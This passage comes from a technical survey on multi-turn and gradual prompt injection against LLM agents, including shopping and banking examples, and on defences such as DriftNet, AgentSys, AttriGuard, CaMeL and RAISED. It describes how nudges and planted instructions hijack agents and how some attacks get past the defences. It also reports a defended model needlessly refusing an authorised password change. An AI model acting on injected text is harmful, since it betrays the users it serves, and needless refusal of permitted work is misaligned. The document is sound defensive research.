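| Contextual Interaction Attack | 54% | 19% | 64.8% |

Zhang and colleagues say this blocks at least 44.8% of Salami Attacks and up to 64.8% of other multi-turn attacks, but the first figure holds only for the fixed version.

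They also prove that the audit should stop any such attack before the total harm passes the refusal threshold. The proof assumes that the harm added message by message is about the same as the harm of sending all the messages at once:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Delta(p_k, c_{k-1}) \approx \Delta(p_1 \oplus p_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus p_n,\ \varepsilon),$$

where $c_{k-1}$ is the conversation before message $k$ and $\varepsilon$ is an empty one. Since 48% of the fixed attacks still succeeded, either this assumption or the judge must often have failed. Crescendo conversations, which generally still worked when pasted into one message, had already given a reason to doubt the assumption.

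To check for false alarms, Zhang and colleagues turned 52 harmless requests into five-message conversations, and the audit refused none of them. With a sample that small, the actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%.

The audit would not help the kettle buyer, because it covers only the user's messages, and the user sent one harmless request. A developer could extend it to tool outputs, but the judge would then have to read forty pages of sales copy and decide whether together they push the agent towards something the user didn't want. Honest shops also write persuasive copy, so the agent's own actions may be better evidence of drift.

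### Labelling every step of a run

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes a detector that reads the log of an agent's run. For each step, the log contains the agent's reasoning, the tool it called, the inputs it passed and the result. A ready-made model called a sentence encoder represents the meaning of each step as 768 numbers. DriftNet adds four more, which mainly record whether the agent used an email or web address outside the user's known contacts.

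A small neural network with under two million parameters then compares every step with all the others, both earlier and later. It estimates the probability that an attack changed the agent's behaviour, and gives each step one of four labels:

- benign, for a step that serves the user's task;
- injection point, for a step whose tool output contains a planted instruction that the agent goes on to follow;
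- hijacked, for an action that serves the attacker;
- failed injection, for a step with a planted instruction that the agent refuses.

In one training example, a user asks a banking agent to apply for a loan and check the fees. The first two steps are benign. The third step, which looks up the fees, is the injection point because its result includes a false security policy. The fourth step is hijacked, and the agent adds the attacker as a beneficiary.

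On 1,722 test runs, DriftNet found 763 of the 775 successful attacks and raised false alarms on 14 (1.5%) of the other 947 runs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it found with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.983 out of 1. DriftNet flagged 1.5% of ordinary honest runs, 2.9% of honest runs designed to look suspicious, and none of the 218 runs in which the agent resisted an attack.

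Reading the steps in order helped most when the agent had followed the attacker only briefly. DriftNet found 98.6% of the attacks from which the agent recovered after one or two steps, while a simple classifier that counted features such as suspicious words and outside addresses found 11.1%.

### The AgentDrift data

DriftNet's training and test runs come from a dataset that Pinjari and Saint-Germain introduced in *AgentDrift* (2026). It contains 12,536 synthetic trajectories about email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records, with 71,024 labelled steps in total. Llama 3.3 70B generated all of them, including the tool results. There are 4,000 ordinary honest runs, 5,536 successful attacks, 1,500 failed attacks and 1,500 "hard negatives" (honest runs with suspicious-looking content).

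Language models can make poor auditors. When Llama reviewed the finished dataset, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, typically because the honest text looked malicious. A model auditing tool outputs could easily make the same mistake.

Neither DriftNet nor AgentDrift includes a gradual injection. The dataset's rules allow at most one injection point or failed injection per trajectory, and every step before it must be benign. The closest pattern is delayed execution, which still has a single source. The agent reads a planted instruction, continues with its task and obeys the instruction a few steps later.

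These labels don't suit the kettle attack. If the search results, a product page and some reviews each push the agent slightly towards one brand, no single one is the injection point. It is also unclear whether the agent has been hijacked when it opens that brand's listing before a cheaper one. A better label for each step would be the probability that the agent eventually buys the attacker's kettle, estimated from copies of the run as in the fair test.

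DriftNet's few misses are also discouraging, because they share features with nudges. In nine of the 12 misses, the supposed injection point contained no recognisable instruction. Pinjari and Saint-Germain reasonably blame errors in the synthetic data, but nudges often contain no instruction either. In 11 of the 12, the agent's harmful actions involved no outside address, and neither would buying the wrong kettle from the intended shop.

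The headline score may also be too high, because details about the user and their company unintentionally reveal much about whether a run was attacked. A lookup using only these details could correctly classify 86.9% of runs in DriftNet's test data, compared with 55.0% for always guessing "not attacked". DriftNet reads names and addresses as part of the text, so it may have learned some of this pattern. The pattern can't easily explain how DriftNet found the exact injection point in 98.7% of attacked runs. But the runs are only 3 to 11 steps long, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain say gradual drift over longer runs is untested.

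AttriGuard, a 2026 defence, doesn't need a label marking the injection point. It re-runs the agent with the influence of outside text weakened and checks whether the agent still makes the same tool call. This works well when outside text shouldn't determine the action, as with a bank transfer the user never mentioned. But a shopping agent's choice should depend on the shop's pages, so that dependence alone isn't suspicious.

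### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers have also looked for drift in a model's internal activity, or activations. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, a paper originally titled *Are you still on track!?*, recorded the activations once after the model had read the user's task, and again after it had also read an outside document. They subtracted the first set from the second:

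$$\text{change} = A(\text{task} + \text{document}) - A(\text{task}).$$

They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the changes caused by clean documents from those caused by documents with a planted instruction. On six open-weight models of the time, it achieved an AUROC of at least 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attacked case higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test data included jailbreaks and malicious requests, which were absent from the training data.

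One result looks promising for detecting gradual attacks. As a model read a planted instruction word by word, its internal state moved steadily further from its state after reading the task alone. When the text contained no planted instruction, the distance was lower and fluctuated.

However, the method seems to detect instructions rather than persuasion. In one test, the same question appeared either as an instruction to the model or as a natural part of the text, and the classifier distinguished the two almost perfectly in the model's later layers. That helps prevent false alarms, but it suggests that the method would miss a nudge written as ordinary product copy. The signal was also weaker when the planted instruction had no build-up sentence before it and, in some models, when the planted text was long. "Task drift", as Abdelnabi and colleagues use the term, can happen within a single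 document. The distance was similar whether or not the model obeyed the planted instruction.

In Bullwinkel and colleagues' 2025 work on Crescendo, their classifier generally rated a harmful reply as less harmful when it was also given the preceding conversation. A gradual approach can therefore weaken the signal that a detector relies on.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) applies the idea to agents, looking for signs that an agent has read an injection at some point in a multi-step run. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report that its classifiers scored above 0.90 AUROC on eight models. But its attack templates state the attacker's goal outright, and detecting that an agent has read an injection doesn't show whether the injection influenced it. They also describe BASIS, a 2026 detector that tries to separate injections a model would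 resist from those it would obey.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines whether such high scores can be trusted, since a classifier may be responding to an incidental difference between clean and attacked pages, such as their layout. To control for this, the researchers replayed 80 recorded web-browsing runs with and without injections, keeping the agent's actions the same. This makes the comparison cleaner but prevents the experiment from capturing drift that builds up through the agent's own actions. The test set contained only 20 runs.

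In long runs, it is also hard to choose which earlier state to compare against. A detector that compares the model's state before and after each page may miss a change spread over forty pages. One that always compares the current state with the state at the start of the run will also detect everything the agent has legitimately learned about kettles. These methods also need access to the model's activations, which companies usually don't have if they use a closed model through its developer's service.

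### Running totals and false alarms

A simpler way to detect slow change is to add up weak evidence. Suppose a detector scores each page from 0 to 1 for how strongly it promotes one brand, and a single page must score 0.5 to trigger an alarm. If nudged pages score 0.3 and honest ones 0.1, no page triggers the alarm. But if the detector adds up the scores and raises an alarm at 2.0, it will catch the attack at the seventh nudged page.

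It will also raise an alarm after twenty benign pages. Ozmen and Majumdar found a related problem when they used the shape of a Crescendo conversation to predict whether the attack would succeed. Their classifiers scored 0.991 AUROC, but mostly by measuring conversation length, because successful attacks ended early and failed ones used all eight turns. When they compared only the first six turns, the score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, and roughly 70% of the predicted successes were wrong.

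The usual remedy is to let the total fall when nothing suspicious happens. Factories have long used this method, called CUSUM, to detect when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment. In a simple version, a page that seems to promote the brand adds one point, any other page subtracts one, and the total can't go below zero. Suppose the detector adds a point for 60% of pages with nudges and 20% of pages without them, independently, and raises an alarm at four points, so that no single page can trigger it on its own.

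| Pages with nudges | Average number of pages before an alarm | Chance of an alarm within 40 pages |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 99% |
| A third, at random | 78 | 39% |
| None | 560 | 6% |

The detector almost always catches an attacker who controls every page, but usually misses one who controls a third of them. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the length of the run, reaching about 51% over 400 honest pages. Raising the alarm level to five points increases the average wait for a false alarm from 560 pages to 2,265, but also increases the average wait to catch the sparser attack from 78 pages to 171.

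Real shopping would probably produce more false alarms than this, because honest pages aren't independent of one another. A user who is curious about one brand may send the agent through that brand's whole catalogue, where nearly every page promotes it.

Attacks are also likely to be rare. If one forty-page run in a thousand contained an attack, the four-point detector would raise about 64 false alarms for every real one, even if the attacker controlled every page. An operator could accept that only if each alarm triggered a simple response, such as asking the user to confirm the purchase.

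## Keeping an agent on its task and undoing drift

The simplest way to keep an agent on its task is to remind it of the task. In AgentLAB, Jiang and colleagues repeated the user's prompt in the context every round. The table shows each attack's success rate without and with the repetition.

| Model | Objective drifting | Task injection | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 92.2% → 69.0% | 93.1% → 95.1% | 48.0% → 32.4% |
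| GPT-4o | 79.2% → 51.7% | 79.9% → 66.7% | 63.3% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% → 31.0% | 21.5% → 20.8% | 51.3% → 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.4% → 37.9% | 86.8% → 68.1% | 34.6% → 24.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% → 10.3% | 43.1% → 31.9% | 67.3% → 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 38.8% → 8.1% |

On GPT-5.1, repetition cut objective drifting by more than half but hardly affected task injection. One possible reason is that objective drifting replaces the user's aim, so a reminder of that aim directly contradicts the attack. Task injection adds a second task but still lets the agent finish the user's, so the agent can follow both the reminder and the attacker.

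The two sets of runs may not cover the same cases. All the objective-drifting rates with repetition match whole numbers out of 29, while GPT-5.1's rate without it matches 14 out of 19. GPT-5.1's fall from 14 in 19 to 9 in 29 is unlikely to be chance, but Claude's improvement may be due to a single purchase. It is also unclear whether the reminder included the instruction to be frugal, which was in the system prompt and not in the user's request. If it didn't, a reminder of the actual goal might work better.

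Repeating a vague goal doesn't make it precise. If nudges have changed what the agent counts as "suitable", rereading "the cheapest suitable kettle" may not change it back. The stronger goal statement in the trading simulation greatly reduced drift, but its writers knew which competing goal to rule out.

Reminders can also interfere with ordinary work. Prompt sandwiching, a similar defence, repeats the user's task after outside text. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, Wen and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of planted commands from 30.66% to 14.69%, with almost no loss in completed tasks. Dhouib and colleagues measured a much smaller fall on Google's Gemma 4 12B, from 39.5% to 34.1%. The same reminder lowered Gemma's score on BFCL, a tool-use benchmark with no attacks, from 57 to 33.

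### Keeping outside text out of the main context

A reminder has to compete with the planted text. AgentSys, the defence that Wen and colleagues built, keeps most of that text away from the agent that makes the decisions. In the kettle shop, it would work like this:

1. Before opening a product page, the main agent declares which facts it will accept and in what form, such as a name (text), a price (number) and a plug type (text).
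2. The page goes to a worker agent, a separate model call with its own short context. The worker sees the page, the list of facts and a log of the tool calls so far. It doesn't see the user's request or the main agent's history.
3. The worker fills in the facts and returns them as JSON, a standard format for structured data. Software rejects a reply that isn't valid JSON. The main agent receives the facts, and the system discards the page and the worker's context.
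4. A worker that needs another tool can call one, and a new worker handles the result. If the call would change something in the outside world, a validator model first compares it with the user's request. The validator never sees the page.
5. If the validator refuses, another model deletes anything in the page that resembles an instruction, and the worker starts again. The number of retries is limited.

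On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys reduced the success rate of planted commands from 30.66% to 0.78%. The agent completed 64.36% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 63.54% without the defence. The separate workers provide most of the protection. Without the validator or page cleaning, they still kept the attack success rate to 2.19%, but the agent completed only 56.10% of its tasks. An automated attacker that revised its text after each failure raised the full system's rate to 2.06%. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

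This design should make gradual injection harder, since forty pages of sales copy reach the main agent as forty short records. The persuasion can't build up in a shared context, and a numeric price field has no room for praise of a brand. But Wen and colleagues tested only planted commands, and they acknowledge that text fields can still carry an attacker's words. The choice of fields matters even when the words are harmless. If the main agent asks for "reliability, from 1 to 10", the worker must rely on the seller's own page, and the main agent receives the seller's opinion as a number with no sign of where it came from.

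The validator wouldn't catch the resulting mistake either, because it checks only the workers' calls and the main agent would buy the kettle. In exploratory tasks, an agent also can't list the important facts in advance, because it doesn't yet know which ones matter.

### Asking what caused each action

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, leave the outside text where it is and test each tool call before the agent makes it. The idea is that the user's request should be the main reason for a call, with outside text supplying only facts and details. They define the control effect of the outside text on a call $c$ at step $t$ as

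$$CE_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c),$$

where $p_t(c)$ is the probability of the call given everything the agent has read, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ is its probability if the same text supplied information but no steering. A large value means that the outside text is driving the call.

Companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison with a second run. Another model rewrites every tool output so far, turning code-like structures into prose and text that addresses the reader into reported statements. For example, an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text contains a recommendation to send one. A stricter setting also weakens claims that one thing makes another necessary. The agent then chooses its next step again from the rewritten context. If it proposes the same tool call as before, the call goes ahead.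 If it uses the same tool with different details, a judge model decides whether the original call still fits the user's task. If it doesn't use the tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call and warns the agent.

On AgentDojo, AttriGuard stopped all four kinds of fixed attack on all four models. An automated attacker with full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts on each of 61 cases succeeded in 6.6% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% against Llama 3.3 70B. Its success rates against the other defences in the same test ranged from 24.6% to 82.0%. AttriGuard's extra run roughly tripled the time per task and caused false alarms on long tasks. Even with no attack, Llama completed about 20% fewer travel tasks of up to 18 tool calls.

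AttriGuard weakens the whole history of tool outputs at once, which is an advantage when many passages each contribute a little. Suppose the agent would buy the attacker's kettle 5% of the time in a shop with no nudges, and each of eight nudges doubles the odds. With all eight, the probability rises to 93%. A defence that removed one nudge at a time would measure a drop only to 87%, a control effect of 0.07, and would flag none of them. AttriGuard would in principle measure the full drop from 93% to 5%, an effect of 2.9.

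It probably would not do so in practice. The rewriting preserves factual claims because the agent needs them to do its job, and a nudge is often just a factual claim. "Premium kettles last three times longer" contains no command and doesn't address the reader, so it would pass through almost unchanged. The second run would then prefer the same kettle for the same reason.

AttriGuard keeps the agent's own earlier actions and comments word for word in the second run, because two runs that planned freely would soon differ by chance and set off false alarms. But if nudges have already led the agent to put the expensive brand at the top of its shortlist, the second run starts from that shortlist. The takeover experiments showed how strongly such a record can influence a model. AttriGuard may therefore catch a nudge that changes the next action more easily than one whose effect is already part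 of the agent's history.

The judge is another weak point in shopping tasks, because both runs would end in a purchase, perhaps of different kettles, and an expensive kettle within the user's budget still fits the request. The attacks that got past AttriGuard also seemed to fit the user's request. In each one, the attacker wanted the agent to visit a particular website, which looked like a reasonable way to gather information for the user. He et al. don't report a test with many small nudges.

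### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents outside text from changing the agent's plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task before seeing any outside text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts the values the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and the developer's policies use these labels to allow or deny each call. For example, a policy might forbid a bank transfer to an account number that came from an email.

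No planted command succeeded against CaMeL in tests by Wen and colleagues or by He and colleagues. However, CaMeL's planner has to work without seeing what the tools return, so the agent completes fewer ordinary tasks. The share completed fell from 63.54% to 29.97% with GPT-4o-mini and from 57.61% to 38.04% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures come from the developers of rival defences, who had no particular reason to tune CaMeL well.

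For the kettle, the privileged model might write this program:

```
listings = search("kettle")
choice = quarantined_model("Which is the cheapest suitable kettle?", listings)
buy(choice)
```

A product page can't add a fourth line to the program to send the user's card details to a stranger. But the second line has a model evaluate all the sales copy. If the nudges sway the model's evaluation, the program runs as planned and buys the attacker's kettle. A policy against buying items named in untrusted text wouldn't help, because every item in the shop is named in untrusted text.

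*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related problem, which it calls branch steering. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for each situation it predicts. An attacker who controls part of the screen can mislead the quarantined model about which situation applies, and the program then follows a branch that was already in the plan but suits the attacker. The plans contained about 40 conditional branches on average, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks, so a more flexible plan gives outside text more decisions to influence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the same limit in a version with several cooperating agents, where untrusted data can select among existing branches but can't create new ones.

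### Replacing the judgement with a rule

The gap in the kettle program is the model's opinion, so the obvious repair is to replace it with a calculation:

```
suitable = [k for k in listings if k.plug == "UK" and k.litres >= 1.5]
choice = min(suitable, key=lambda k: k.price)
```

Praise has no effect on this program. In AgentLAB's T-shirt example, a shop could have stored all the user's requirements as data, and the rule would then have picked the $13.71 shirt over the $49.99 one no matter how many nudges the attacker planted.

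The rule can still give a wrong result if its inputs are false. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends a design in which a separate model call processes each document and ordinary code combines the results, using an operation that tolerates tampering with any one of them. Taking the minimum price doesn't meet that requirement, because a single falsely low price determines the result. The program can compare the listed price with the amount at the checkout and stop if they differ, but a false plug type is harder to check before the kettle arrives.

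The rule also stops working as a safeguard once it depends on sellers' claims, because an attacker can then change the result with a false number instead of persuasive prose. Suppose the user wants good value and the program divides each shirt's price by how long it should last. The claim that the expensive shirt lasts three times as long still wouldn't make it the better buy, but if its seller claimed four times as long, it would cost about $12.50 for the time an ordinary shirt lasts, and the program would choose it over the $13.71 one.

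For many tasks, nobody can write the rule. A user may want a present that a friend will like, a hotel that feels quiet, a shortlist of job applicants or a fair summary of what reviewers think. The evidence for these tasks is in prose that a model has to interpret. Separate model calls still help. If each call scores one hotel without seeing the others, a dishonest hotel can inflate its own score but can't use its page to make its rivals look worse. A booking site's owner controls every page, so they could still raise one hotel's score and lower the others.

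*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies the deepest open problem for this kind of defence as tasks in which untrusted content has to determine an action. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve the action, but people who have to approve many actions stop reading them carefully. If the agent's output is a summary or a recommendation, there may be no action to approve. CaMeL was explicitly not designed to prevent misleading text.

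A developer can at least check whether a plan relies on a model's opinion before running it. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, tracks whether each value in CaMeL's program came from the user, a tool or the quarantined model. One of their example policies forbids a program from messaging a recipient that came from an untrusted source. A similar policy could require that no purchase depend on the quarantined model's output. It would reject the first kettle program but accept the second, provided the shop supplied the plug types and prices as data. It would also reject every useful plan for buying a present or booking a hotel.

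### Training the model to ignore planted text

Training leaves the agent's design alone and changes the model. Dhouib and colleagues' method, RAISED, starts with two copies of a model. The first copy invents tasks that require tools, solves them, and writes injections for some of the tool outputs. The second copy then trains on these tasks, with the injections in some of them. For each token, the training minimises

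$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \parallel p),$$

where $q$ is the first copy's next-token probabilities without the injection and $p$ is the second copy's, with or without it. The second copy learns to respond as though the planted text weren't there.

Dhouib and colleagues developed this method, published in October 2026, partly because they had noticed that earlier training made some defended models reluctant to act on anything a tool output suggested, even when the task required it. In one example, a user authorised an agent to change a password and told it to finish the job alone. The original model retrieved the verification code and completed the change, but the defended model stopped and asked the user for the code.

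RAISED includes many tasks in which following a tool's guidance is correct. On AgentDojo, it reduced successful attacks on Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0%, while ordinary task completion fell only from 84.5% to 83.5%. SecAlign++, an earlier training method, reduced attacks about as much but left ordinary completion at 77.3%. The gap in completion was wider on AgentDyn, where third-party content can also include instructions the agent has to follow. Without an attack, Gemma completed 60.0% of AgentDyn tasks after RAISED and 45.6% after SecAlign++.

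The objective would suit nudges as well as commands, since it requires only that the planted text make no difference. Teaching a model which text to disregard is difficult, because honest sellers also praise their kettles' reliability. A model that learned to ignore all such praise would be useless to someone who wanted a reliable kettle. Dhouib and colleagues didn't test gradual injections.

### Recovering from drift

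When prevention fails, deleting the messages after the point where the agent went wrong and letting it continue from there restores its context but doesn't undo its actions in the outside world. If the agent ordered a kettle, for example, the order still stands, and with no memory of it the agent may buy a second one.

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system that starts from the step where a separate detector estimates the drift may have begun. A small language model works backwards from that step and decides whether each step served the user's task. For a step that didn't, it lists the changes the agent made outside its own context, such as sending a message or deleting a file. It then reads the documentation of the apps involved to judge whether the agent could reverse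 each change. The model stops when it finds several steps in a row that served the task.

If the agent only read things while off its task, the system then deletes the messages from the drifted part and restarts the agent from before it. If the agent changed anything, the system stops and sends a report to a person. It doesn't reverse changes itself, even those it considers reversible. El Hamraoui and colleagues leave automatic reversal to future work.

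Deleting messages may also fail if the planted text is still on the page, because the agent will probably read it again. In that case the system restarts the agent with a warning about the source. The researchers tested both situations on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps such as Gmail and Spotify, using a planted instruction that gave the agent a different task. The agent was GPT-4o, and the small recovery model was IBM's Granite 3.3 2B, which the researchers had trained for the job.

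| | Planted text gone after restart | Planted text still there |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 35.3% | 42.5% |
| Attack, no recovery | 0% | 0% |
| Recovery by Granite | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Recovery by GPT-4o | 32.5% | 45.0% |

The figures are AppWorld's task-completion scores. GPT-4o scored 35.3% in one set of runs without an attack and 42.5% in the other, so differences of a few points mean little. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent, made less use of the warning. With the text still in place, Granite restored its score to only 7.5%, compared with 20.0% without an attack.

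The method relies on a clear turning point, which a single planted instruction provides. It assumes that every step after the drift begins is off-task. In a gradual attack, nudged steps may alternate with ordinary ones, and a few ordinary steps in a row would end the search too early. The search also moves only backwards, so it would miss anything the agent did after the step the detector supplied.

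The kettle buyer is a harder case. El Hamraoui and colleagues define drift as starting when the run no longer matches any correct way of doing the task. Many correct runs include opening an expensive kettle's page and reading its reviews. An agent could read forty biased pages and still buy the cheapest kettle, so the first clearly wrong step is the purchase. The system would then send the case to a person, because the agent has spent money. If someone cancelled the order and restarted the agent from the step before it, all forty pages would still be in its context, and it might well choose the same kettle again.

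A developer could avoid this by separating the choice of product from the purchase. The agent would put a kettle in the basket and stop. A fresh copy of the model, given only the user's request and a table of prices and specifications, would then choose from the same listings. If the two chose different kettles, the user could decide before the shop charged the card.
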